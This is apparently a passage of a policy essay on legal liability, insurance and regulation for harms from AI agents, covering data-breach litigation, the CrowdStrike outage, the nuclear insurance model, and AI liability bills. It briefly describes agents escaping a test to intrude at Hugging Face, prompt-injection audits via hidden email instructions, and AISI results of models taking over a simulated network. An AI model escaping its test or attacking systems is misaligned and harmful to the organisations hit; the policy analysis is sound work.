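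The travel agency's emergency contact would therefore have a stronger claim to standing if she found her own details circulating among criminals, though even that might not be enough in every court. Inside Class Actions' *Standing in the Dark* (2025) contrasts the Elephant decision with one from 2023, in which another federal appeals court found that leaked licence numbers did not give people standing. The Supreme Court might have resolved the conflict, but the parties to the Elephant case settled and the Court dismissed the petition, according to Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026).

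Trial judges have been strict this year. In April a federal court in Georgia dismissed a suit over a breach at Bitcoin Depot, which runs cryptocurrency cash machines, because the claimant had not described any specific misuse of his data (Maatman, Bjork and Garippo, *Georgia Federal Court Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue*, 2026). In a Maryland case, 17 people sued a health technology company. Six of them alleged fairly specific harm, but none could tie it closely enough to the breach or to information the company held (Mealey's, *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability*, 2026). State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, and some are more generous.

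#### Arbitration and purely financial loss

Customers who do have standing may have agreed not to sue as a group. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that AT&T had advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced a clause that required them to arbitrate individually instead of joining a class action. The budgeting app could put the same clause in its terms, and hardly anybody would go to arbitration over $10. Some lawyers have responded by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once, since the company often has to pay a fee on each. The emergency contact never agreed to any terms, so an arbitration clause would not bind her.

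She is more likely to run into the rule against recovering purely financial loss in negligence. The rule also prevents some companies that bear the cost of a leak from recovering it. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to let banks recover what they had spent replacing cards and refunding fraud after a breach at Schnuck Markets, a supermarket chain. The court limited the banks to what their contracts with the card networks provided. That is reasonable for a bank, which can negotiate over such losses beforehand, but it does not help someone who has no contract with anyone involved.

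### What class actions pay

A class action lets one case represent everyone affected, which should solve the problem of small claims. Most of the large ones settle. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Approves $117.5 Million Settlement in 'Complex' Comcast Data Breach Case*, calls the Comcast agreement one of the largest of its kind. The breach may have leaked the data of 35.1 million customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The 10 Biggest Data Breach Settlements of 2026* (2026). AT&T's settlement covers two breaches. The one involving Social Security numbers affected 73 million current and former customers, according to IBTimes UK's *AT&T 2024 Data Breach Settlement Could Pay Eligible Americans up to $5,000* (2026). Conduent, which processes health data, has offered $80 million. Levine (2026), in *Conduent $80M Data Breach Settlement Not Yet Approved*, reports that a judge asked for more information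 about the offer in October before deciding whether to approve it.

| Company | People | Settlement | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comcast | 35.1 million | $117.5 million | $3.35 |
| AT&T (the breach with Social Security numbers) | 73 million | $149 million | $2.04 |
| Conduent (proposed) | 62 million | $80 million | $1.29 |

At Comcast's rate, the travel agency would pay $67,000 for its 20,000 records. That is about 2.2% of the $3 million that the leak cost other people, so a q of 2% is plausible. The comparison is rough, because the $150 average loss is invented and people in a very large breach may lose less each. The agency might well pay nothing, since few lawyers would take a case worth $67,000. Both amounts are far below the sixth of their losses that victims would have to recover for the address rule to pay for itself.

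People who file claims get more than the average because so few file. FOX 4's *Millions of AT&T customers to receive payouts* (2026) estimates payments of $39 to $40 for people whose Social Security numbers leaked and about $8 for others in the same breach. The administrator received nearly 4.9 million claims across the two breaches. Even if all those claims had come from the larger group of 73 million people, fewer than 7% of that group would have filed.

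TransUnion may shrink such settlements further. Every member of a class must have standing to collect damages, but the Supreme Court expressly left open whether they must all show standing before a judge certifies the class. Certification often pushes a company to settle, so requiring proof from 35 million people at that stage would remove much of the pressure to do so.

### Fixed sums, attorneys general and fines

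A legislature can fix a sum per person, known as statutory damages, so that victims need not prove their losses. California lets consumers claim between roughly $100 and $800 each when certain kinds of personal data leak because a business lacked reasonable security. If such a law covered the travel agency and all 20,000 people, the minimum would be $2 million, or two thirds of their losses. But a sum per person that suits a small breach produces an enormous total in a large one. At $100 each, Conduent would owe $6.2 billion. And in federal court, a statutory right to damages does not by itself give anyone standing, which is why 6,332 claimants against TransUnion were unsuccessful.

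State attorneys general avoid most of these obstacles, as in California's suit against OpenAI, and arbitration clauses that their citizens have agreed to do not bind them. In TransUnion, the Supreme Court reasoned that deciding how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers is a job for the government, not for uninjured citizens. In July 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general reached an $18 million settlement with the genetic testing firm 23andMe. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the settlement included new requirements for protecting customers' data. A private settlement that only pays people imposes no such requirements. But an attorney general's office takes on few cases, and it is much more likely to pursue 23andMe than a travel agency with forty staff.

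The European Union relies more on fines. Its General Data Protection Regulation allows up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for inadequate security, and double that for violating the regulation's basic principles. Fines suit diffuse harm because a regulator can impose them without counting victims or valuing the time they lost. But the regulator must still learn of the breach, and if it learns of only a few breaches, its fines need a multiplier, just as damages do.

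### What breach notification has achieved

Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty American states passed laws that require companies to tell people about certain breaches of their personal data. A victim who receives a notice can sue, or freeze her credit before somebody borrows in her name. Lawmakers also hoped companies would improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of disclosing a breach.

Romanosky and colleagues made the first serious attempt to measure the effect, using identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so the study could compare changes in states with and without one. In outline, its regression is

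reports = α + β × law + controls + state effect + period effect + error,

where "law" is 1 once a state's law applies and 0 before. The state effect removes lasting differences between, say, California and North Dakota, and the period effect removes national trends. The published estimate is that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The reports do not separate thefts by cause, so the study had to infer that the fall came from breaches. Such breaches caused at most 35% of the thefts whose origin anyone knew, which makes this a modest gain.

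The fall in identity theft under breach notification laws may not have lasted. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also find a fall for 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period to 2019. They don't find fewer breaches or fewer exposed records either, even under laws that let residents sue. Their result for breaches is weaker than their result for identity theft, because notification laws reveal breaches that companies would once have kept quiet. Recorded breaches could therefore stay level while actual breaches fell, a problem that led Romanosky and colleagues to study identity theft instead.

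Averages can also hide differences between the laws. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) examines individual provisions by comparing each state that adopted one with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar trend until then.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must also notify a state regulator | About −10% |
| Law covers encrypted data | About −10% |
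| Basic notice to consumers | −3% to −5% |
| Victims may sue | −3% to −5% |
| Company must disclose even low-risk breaches | About +5% |

The increase in the last row might mean that people who receive too many letters stop reading them, or that the letters prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have missed, since all these studies count reports rather than thefts. Kesari partly disagrees with Vaaler and Greenwood even though their work on identity theft uses the same federal data, so the choice of method clearly matters. Still, Kesari's ranking makes sense, because a consumer who learns of a leak can do little to the company, while a regulator can investigate.

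There is little evidence that embarrassment alone makes companies improve their security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examines 302 Home Depot stores after the company lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. It compares the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with the other 114, because angry customers could switch more easily where a Lowe's was close. Sales at the 188 stores did not fall relative to the others in the weeks after the news broke. The sales estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with a drop of around 15%, but the estimate for visits rules out a relative fall of more than about 5%. The method would miss a fall that affected all the stores equally. Even so, if customers barely react when their own card numbers are stolen, they will hardly react when the victims are strangers.

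Notification laws could do more about harms involving AI agents if they required reports to regulators and covered more than personal data. Existing laws would generally not make the budgeting app disclose the $10 fee, or make a firm disclose that attackers had used its agent against a hospital. If compulsory reporting raised the chance of paying damages from 2% to 20%, the budgeting company would spend $46,100 on care, the same as if damages were multiplied by ten without such reporting. Multiplying damages by five as well would make the company's expected payment equal the harm, and courts could plausibly award that much.

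### Lawyers and paperwork

Critics of mass litigation say that it rewards lawyers and form-filling more than security. They can point to the AT&T case, where legal fees come out of the fund before customers are paid, and anyone who wants more than the flat payment must produce documents showing losses "fairly traceable" to the breach. The administrator flagged about 804,000 claims as possibly fraudulent. AT&T admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether it had been careless. A company that expects such a lawsuit may also tell its investigators to write down as little as possible, so that claimants have fewer records to demand, and so learn less from the breach.

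The usual reply is that deterrence depends on how much the company pays, not on who receives the money. AT&T's funds are non-reversionary, meaning unclaimed money does not go back to the company, so it pays the full $177 million however few customers apply. The lawyers' fee is also the only reason anybody sues over $10. The reply seems right about deterrence, although money that goes to lawyers and false claimants does nothing for the victims.

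A settlement that costs a company a few dollars per leaked record, with no finding of fault, in practice resembles strict liability at a very low rate. It gives the company some reason to prevent breaches and keep fewer records. Infosecurity Magazine suggests that such lawsuits may come to drive security more than regulatory fines do, which is possible for a company with 35 million customers. But the incentive is much weaker for the travel agency if it could delete 5,000 emergency contacts as soon as their friends were home. With a 3% yearly chance of a leak and Comcast's $3.35 per person, deleting them would be worth about $500 a year to the agency, compared with $22,500 to the people in the files.

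## Catastrophic harms and failures shared by many deployers

A company may also ignore part of a harm because the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a firm with $20 million of assets runs an agent that adjusts the chemicals at several cities' waterworks, and an attacker who took over the agent could do $1 billion of damage. After such an attack, the firm would have a 50% chance of having to pay, but it could pay at most its $20 million. It therefore treats the disaster as a $10 million loss.

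With the same p(x) as before, and x as yearly spending in thousands of dollars, the right amount of care is 10 × ln(100,000), or about $115,000, which would leave $10,000 a year of expected harm. The firm actually spends 10 × ln(1,000), or about $69,000, which leaves $1 million a year of expected harm. The firm saves $46,000 a year at an expected cost to other people of $990,000.

Once the possible harm exceeds what the firm owns, its spending stops rising.

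| Possible harm | Right spending on care | The firm's spending | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $76,000 | $69,000 | $20,000 |
| $100 million | $92,000 | $69,000 | $100,000 |
| $1 billion | $115,000 | $69,000 | $1 million |
| $10 billion | $138,000 | $69,000 | $10 million |

The 1/q multiplier doesn't help here, because the firm would go bankrupt whether the award was $1 billion or $2 billion. Even if victims were certain to sue and win, the firm would spend only $76,000 and leave $500,000 of expected harm. The formula leaves out managers' worries about their jobs and reputations, but a manager would lose the same job whether the damage was $100 million or $1 billion.

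Some economists have doubted that such firms take too little care. T. R. Beard argued in 1990 that a firm bankrupted by an accident would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so care costs it less than it appears to. The firm might then take the right amount of care or even too much. In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) reply that a firm run for its shareholders would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than keep it where victims could collect it, so every dollar of care costs the shareholders a full dollar. They prove that under-capitalised firms always take too little care, at least if they have no debt. The dispute hardly matters for the waterworks firm, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident reduces the cost of a dollar of care by at most a tenth of a cent.

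### Arranging to have little to lose

The firm's owners can also limit the assets available to pay for harm. Under limited liability, shareholders lose only what they have invested in a company, so they can move a dangerous activity into one that owns very little. If the waterworks firm moved its agent into a subsidiary with $1 million of assets, the subsidiary would spend about $39,000 on care, and expected harm would rise from $1 million to $20 million a year. Courts can sometimes make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, but they rarely do.

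Oil shippers reacted in much the same way to the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills. Van ’t Veld and colleagues collected press reports from the time, which describe some shippers preparing to split their fleets into single-ship companies. Refiners stopped taking legal ownership of oil until it reached their plants, and a Texas trader offered to own it in transit and bear the risk for at least ten cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the Act, so the figures can't show how much of the rise it caused, but the press reports leave little doubt that companies were trying to avoid liability.

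Liability can also change which firms survive. If large firms have no cost advantage, small ones can undercut them, because a small firm can avoid more of its potential liability through bankruptcy. An AI start-up with a laptop and a rented model is even easier to set up than a shipping company with one tanker, and it has no asset comparable to the ship that victims could seize.

### One flaw at many deployers

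Losses that each look manageable can also add up to a catastrophe if they happen at the same time. Suppose 10,000 travel agencies rent the same assistant and use the address rule, so each has a 1% yearly chance of a leak that costs other people $3 million. If the leaks are unrelated, about 100 agencies have one each year. But the software company's code enforces the rule for every agency, so a single flaw in that code could disable it for all of them at once.

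| | Unrelated leaks | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a leak at any one agency | 1% | 1% |
| Average claims per year | $300 million | $300 million |
| Claims in an ordinary year | $210 million to $390 million | None |
| Claims in the worst year of a hundred | About $370 million | $30 billion |

An insurer could cover the unrelated leaks out of each year's premiums, but the shared flaw would bankrupt it. The agencies couldn't cover the claims either, because they own only $600,000 each, or $6 billion in total. The $24,000 cap in each agency's contract would limit what the software company owes them to $240 million, less than 1% of the claims.

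The agencies have little reason to look for the flaw. Suppose an outside review costing $50,000 would find it. An agency that expected to pay the whole $4 million cost of its own leak would save 1% of that, or $40,000 a year, so it would not buy the review, even though the review would save all the agencies and their customers $400 million. The software company would save $2.4 million a year in capped damages, so it would pay for the review but not for a $5 million redesign.

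An agency could protect itself by renting a less popular assistant. This would also slightly reduce the harm to everyone in the worst year, but nobody would pay the agency for that benefit. Negligence law is unlikely to encourage this choice either, because a court would struggle to call a firm careless for using the same product as most careful firms.

Shared language models make the problem worse because many different products are built on them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes how an error in a base model spreads across applications and through successive rounds of adaptation, until it is hard to tell where the harm began. A hospital's appointment system and a bank's complaints desk might fail on the same morning without the hospital or the bank knowing that they share a supplier.

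In 2025 hackers broke into the systems behind Drift, an AI chatbot that companies add to their websites. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported an expert estimate that the resulting data theft potentially affected at least 700 organisations. The thieves could search the data that the supplier held for an organisation's passwords and keys, however well that organisation had protected its own network.

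### Who paid for the CrowdStrike outage

The best-documented case of a shared failure is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which involved neither an attacker nor an AI agent. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a defective software update that crashed 8.5 million computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and put its losses at more than $500 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

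More than two years later, it is still unsettled who will bear much of the loss.

| Claim | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Delta against CrowdStrike | A Georgia judge let most of it proceed in May 2025; CrowdStrike has sued Delta too |
| Passengers against CrowdStrike | A federal court dismissed a class action in June 2025; one passenger has asked the Supreme Court to hear his case |
| Passengers against Delta | A federal judge revived some claims in January 2026 |
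| United Airlines against its cyber insurer | The insurer refuses to pay |

Delta has therefore borne its $500 million loss itself so far. CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, or under 2% of the loss, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports that Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence, which matters because courts are often less willing to enforce a contractual cap on liability when the supplier was grossly negligent. Delta had withdrawn a product liability claim before the ruling, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

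The passengers suing CrowdStrike faced a US law, not specific to software, that bars state-law claims related to airline services. CrowdStrike welcomed a ruling that the law also protects an airline's supplier. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) describes the passenger's argument that appeals courts increasingly disagree about how broadly the law applies. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports a ruling that lets customers pursue Delta, the company they had dealt with. The travel agency would be in Delta's position if its supplier failed.

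Insurance has not resolved the losses any faster. United's insurer says third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

Delta's customers could not have prevented the faulty update, and perhaps Delta couldn't have either. But airlines with the same supplier recovered at very different speeds. United cancelled only about 1,500 flights, and most airlines were back to normal within a few days. A deployer can limit the damage from a shared flaw it can't remove, for instance by keeping a manual fallback. A rule that made the supplier bear the whole loss would give deployers less reason to prepare.

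### Charging for near misses

Some disasters would leave no one able to sue or pay damages. If an AI system caused the deaths of most of a country's people, a court could not set a useful amount of damages afterwards, and the threat of a lawsuit would not make even the richest developer more careful.

In 2024, Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in an uninsurable catastrophe. The added damages would reflect the larger risk, and would apply even if the company had not been malicious or reckless.

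For example, suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a system with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the developer could pay only a twentieth of the $1 trillion. Suppose the weakness behind that risk also has a 1% chance each year of causing a minor accident. If the developer had to pay $1 billion in punitive damages for each minor accident, it would pay an average of $10 million a year, which equals the expected harm, and it could afford the award.

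The calculation assumes that the minor accidents and the catastrophic risk have the same cause. A developer that found a cheap way to prevent the minor accidents, but left the catastrophic risk alone, would avoid the damages without making anyone much safer. Weil would therefore make awards larger where precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. A jury would probably struggle to estimate that reduction, or to tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million.

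American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has suggested that such awards should not normally exceed about nine times the compensation. If the minor accident did $1 million of damage, a $1 billion award would be a thousand times the compensation. The proposal also depends on the victim choosing to sue. Hugging Face chose not to, although the intrusion there was a fair example of a near miss, since the agents had escaped their test and could have attacked a more dangerous target. And a developer that knew it could owe $1 billion for a near miss would have a strong reason to keep quiet about one. Compulsory reporting and a public authority with the power to impose the charge would avoid some of these problems, but that would be a form of regulation.

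For the waterworks firm, the proposal does nothing. It can no more pay $1 billion for a near miss than for the disaster.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

The most direct remedy for a firm with too little to lose is to require it to hold more assets. If the law required $200 million of assets before anyone could run an agent at a waterworks, the firm would spend about $92,000 on care, and expected harm would fall from $1 million to $100,000 a year. But someone would have to tie up an extra $180 million. If that money could earn 1% more elsewhere, the rule would cost $1.8 million a year, about twice what it saved. The rule would also keep out small firms that might be better at the work.

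Insurance can put the same money at stake more cheaply, because the insurer does not need a separate $1 billion for every customer. Suppose the law made the firm buy $1 billion of cover, and the insurer could observe the firm's care and base the premium on it. The firm would spend about $108,000 on care, expected harm would fall to $20,000, and the insurer would expect to pay out $10,000 a year. Even a premium twenty times that payout would be far less than the cost of holding the assets.

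The firm would not buy this policy voluntarily, because even at a perfectly fair premium, care and insurance together would cost it about $39,000 a year more than care and the risk of bankruptcy do now. This is the main argument for making the insurance compulsory. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that the developers who win the market may be those who most underestimate the danger, an effect known as the winner's curse. With compulsory insurance, they would have to pay a premium based on the risk estimate of an insurer, who has less reason to be optimistic.

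The effect of insurance depends heavily on how well the insurer can check a firm's security. Nobody has claims data for $1 billion AI disasters, so the insurer would have to work out how one might happen and inspect for the weaknesses involved. If it charged every waterworks firm the same premium, a firm would lose nothing by being careless and might take less care than it does uninsured.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes making insurance compulsory only for catastrophes. Requiring every travel agency to carry $1 million of cover would help some victims of ordinary leaks but would do nothing about a disaster a thousand times larger. The article also proposes barring developers from using a pure captive, an insurer that a company sets up to cover only itself. A captive adds no outside inspector, and if it holds only its parent's money, it adds little ability to pay.

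Shared failures are still uninsurable. An insurer that covers 1,000 waterworks firms can promise each $1 billion only if they won't all claim it at once. If they all run the same model, one failure could affect every firm, so the insurer would have to hold up to $1 trillion or limit its total payout, which would leave the victims with a fraction of their losses.

### The nuclear model

The American nuclear industry has faced a similar problem since the 1950s. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not offer unlimited cover. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance, promised federal money for damage beyond that coverage, and capped the total. Private cover was initially limited to somewhere between $50 million and $65 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*.

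The reactors themselves have since taken over most of the government's part. These are the figures as of July 2025 in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers | $500 million per site |
| Charges after an accident | All 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million each | About $15 billion |
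| Surcharge | The same reactors, up to about $7.9 million each | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed sum |

The total is a little over $16 billion. A site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for its private insurance, and the shared charges are due only after an accident. The statute, in OpenJurist's copy, ties those charges to a requirement to carry as much private insurance as the market offers, so private coverage can grow as insurers become more confident.

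Claims go through the operator's cover even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Victims therefore have one place to claim, and suppliers don't each need to insure against the same disaster. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families. The pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That was about half the private insurance available, so the accident is little evidence of how well the shared charges would work.

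The pool is better at paying victims than at punishing carelessness. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the charges fall equally on every large reactor, so after a $16 billion accident, a well-run reactor would owe about $166 million, the same as the reactor that caused it. The careless operator would also lose its plant, which is a powerful reason to be careful, but that reason would exist without the Act. The equal charge gives operators a reason to watch one another, as they have done through their inspection institute since Three Mile Island.

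Trout would adapt the scheme to AI by making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

Nuclear law, however, puts liability on the company that runs the reactor, not the one that designed it. The equivalent in AI is the deployer. Trout chooses the developer because the developer is usually the least-cost avoider for highly autonomous systems and generally has more money. Both reasons are sound for a model that breaks out of a test, but weaker for the waterworks, where a city and a contractor decided to let an agent control the chemicals. If only the developer could be liable, neither the city nor the contractor would have a legal reason to install a simple valve that limits the dose.

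The shared charge also works only because reactors seldom fail together. When one is damaged, nearly all the others keep selling electricity and can pay. If 10,000 deployers of the same model formed a pool, they could all face claims of their own at the same time. A pool of developers with different models would be safer, but there are few such developers. Five companies would each have to contribute over $3 billion to match the nuclear total.

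### The cap and the subsidy objection

Critics regard the cap on nuclear liability as a subsidy. Operators keep the profits from running reactors but pay no premium for the part of a disaster that exceeds $16 billion. If a reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $100 billion accident, the expected cost above the cap would be about $840,000 a year, not much less than the whole premium the site now pays. The true probability is unknown, so the subsidy could be much larger or smaller.

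*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that the objection to public backing is stronger for AI. A government can defend backing a vaccine in a pandemic because everyone benefits from it quickly. But commercial firms build most AI for profit, so it is less clear that the public should cover their losses.

Trout defends a liability cap by arguing that one already exists, because no company can pay more than it has. A legal cap set well above that amount, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would put more money at stake than unlimited liability does now. He is right, so removing a cap does not always make a company more careful. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers take more care, and thinks they would mostly just do less.

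That second claim is less convincing. Under Shavell's formula, each tenfold increase in the amount at stake adds only $23,000 to spending on care, but that extra spending cuts the chance of disaster by 90%. Real precautions against the worst disasters may be less effective, but a small change in spending can still change the risk substantially. If an activity is dangerous enough, the best precaution may be to do less of it.

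### What large firms stand to lose

Liability gives stronger incentives to companies with more assets, and many important developers and deployers are worth far more than $20 million. If a company that could pay in full ran the waterworks agent, with the same 50% chance of having to pay, it would spend about $108,000 and leave $20,000 of expected harm. That remaining harm is twice the ideal figure but a fiftieth of what the small firm leaves. A large company also has more customers and more of its own business to lose, as Delta found. For most harms short of a catastrophe, its assets do not limit its incentives.

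But victims have to be able to reach those assets. CrowdStrike has relied on limits to its liability and on a law about airlines, and neither depends on whether it could afford to pay. Similarly, a developer's wealth does little to make it careful about a small deployer's customers if the deployer has agreed to pay the developer's legal bills, though that promise is worthless once the deployer is bankrupt.

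A company's size therefore matters most when the company is directly liable to the people it might harm. One way to arrange this, which van ’t Veld and colleagues list, is to extend liability to those who do business with a firm that can't pay. If the developer had to cover whatever the waterworks firm could not, it would have a reason to ask who was using its model and for what, and perhaps to refuse to supply a contractor that had $20 million in assets and no insurance. This would fail if the firm had downloaded an open-weight model without the developer's knowledge.

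### Bills that would shield developers

By contrast, Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1 billion of damage, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). It could also meet the conditions by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

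If a liability shield applies only above a damage threshold, a careless developer could owe $900 million for a $900 million disaster and nothing for one that cost $1.1 billion. The Price-Anderson Act also limits what companies owe, but in return it requires the nuclear industry to provide $16 billion for victims, whereas the Illinois bill required only documents.

OpenAI testified in support of the bill, then told the Illinois Senate in May that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company said it had backed other parts of the bill and that people had misread its silence about the safe harbor. Experts had already told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and it was still in committee in April. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July. The law requires independent audits,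 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would also give some developers "immunity from civil liability", but it covers errors by AI systems that licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. The bill had not left committee by June 2026. Liability handles harms such as a misdiagnosis at one clinic fairly well. If thousands of clinics used a tool with the same flaw, the doctors' own insurers would find the losses much harder to absorb, and the bill would shield the developer from having to help pay.

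Most of the newer federal proposals would create liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would let people sue developers and operators over hacking by agents, as would the AI Agent Accountability Act. Another House draft, from October, aimed to make it easier to sue developers for harm from AI, according to Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, released in March, would make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable where both had contributed to a harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains. Under that draft, if the waterworks firm and its developer had both been careless, the victims could collect the full $1 billion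 from the developer, if the developer had enough money.

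## What regulators add, and whether there should be one or several

Because the waterworks firm owns only $20 million, no award of damages, however large, would make it much more careful, but a modest fine might. The firm spends $69,000 a year on care and should spend $115,000. The extra care would leave it about $36,000 a year worse off, even after allowing for the smaller risk of bankruptcy. If a regulator inspected one in ten such firms each year, a $370,000 fine for skimping on care would make the extra spending worthwhile. Expected harm would then fall from $1 million a year to $10,000.

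The fine works where damages fail, because the regulator can impose it before any accident, while the firm can still afford it. But the regulator has to know what care the firm should be taking and find out whether the firm is taking it.

### Standards, audits, reports and fines

A minimum standard binds a deployer that never expects a lawsuit, and a firm with no security staff can learn from it what to do. Its usual weakness is that it goes out of date. Britain's network-security rules date from 2018, and the government has concluded that they cover too few organisations and require too little for current threats, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The government announced a replacement in July 2024, but twenty-eight months later the House of Commons was still considering amendments from the Lords, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications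 challenges* (2026) reports. The Bill would let ministers update the rules without a new Act each time, which should help, although TRT World's *New law seeks to forge Britain's digital shield* mentions the worry that the Bill gives ministers too much power.

Standards can also arrive late. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

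A licence lets a regulator turn away a firm that could never pay for the harm it might do, and an audit can catch carelessness before it hurts anyone. But both can end up checking only paperwork. Most medium-sized companies have policies on keeping logs, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that they often cannot prove the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An auditor who only reads policies would pass these companies. The auditor may also be lenient to avoid losing a client, since the company usually pays for the audit. At the travel agency, a better audit would send the assistant a few emails with hidden instructions and check how it responds. This test would take an afternoon and be hard to fake.

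Compulsory incident reports can show a regulator that many firms have the same weakness, which lawsuits seldom do. The British Bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within three days. In October 2026 the government added an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Firms may still withhold reports if they expect them to become evidence against them. American aviation deals with this by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially and generally sparing them penalties for unintentional ones. Similar protection for AI deployers would probably produce more reports, but victims who couldn't see them would lose evidence for their claims.

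Fines depend on enforcement, and Colorado's new AI law suggests there may be little of it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* makes the attorney general the only enforcer and provides $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, a firm that breaks the law will usually get 60 days to fix the violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

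Suppose a law with those penalties required the travel agency's address rule (Colorado's does not). Going without the rule saves the agency $10,000 a year after its own expected losses. If this counted as one violation, a regulator would have to inspect the agency every other year for a $20,000 fine to offset the saving. Even those inspections would not deter the agency under the 60-day period, because it could wait for the notice, switch the rule on and pay no fine.

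Firms can also influence the rules or the people who enforce them, which economists call capture. Colorado's earlier law, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination by algorithms, but a narrower law replaced it before it took effect. Ropes & Gray (2026) trace the change to criticism from the federal government and the state's governor. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay even the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). This doesn't prove capture, because the legislature may have decided that the first law would cost too much. But Schwartzstein and Shleifer mention an older argument that liability is more open to bribery and pressure than regulation, because a lawsuit puts much more money at stake than an inspection.

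### The AI Security Institute's tests

The travel agency can check its own settings but can't find out what the next generation of models could do to them, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for an imaginary research company, and expected every model released in 2026 to fail the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The researchers started the models on a machine connected to the network, without login details, and told them only to gain control of the research department's Windows systems.

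| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

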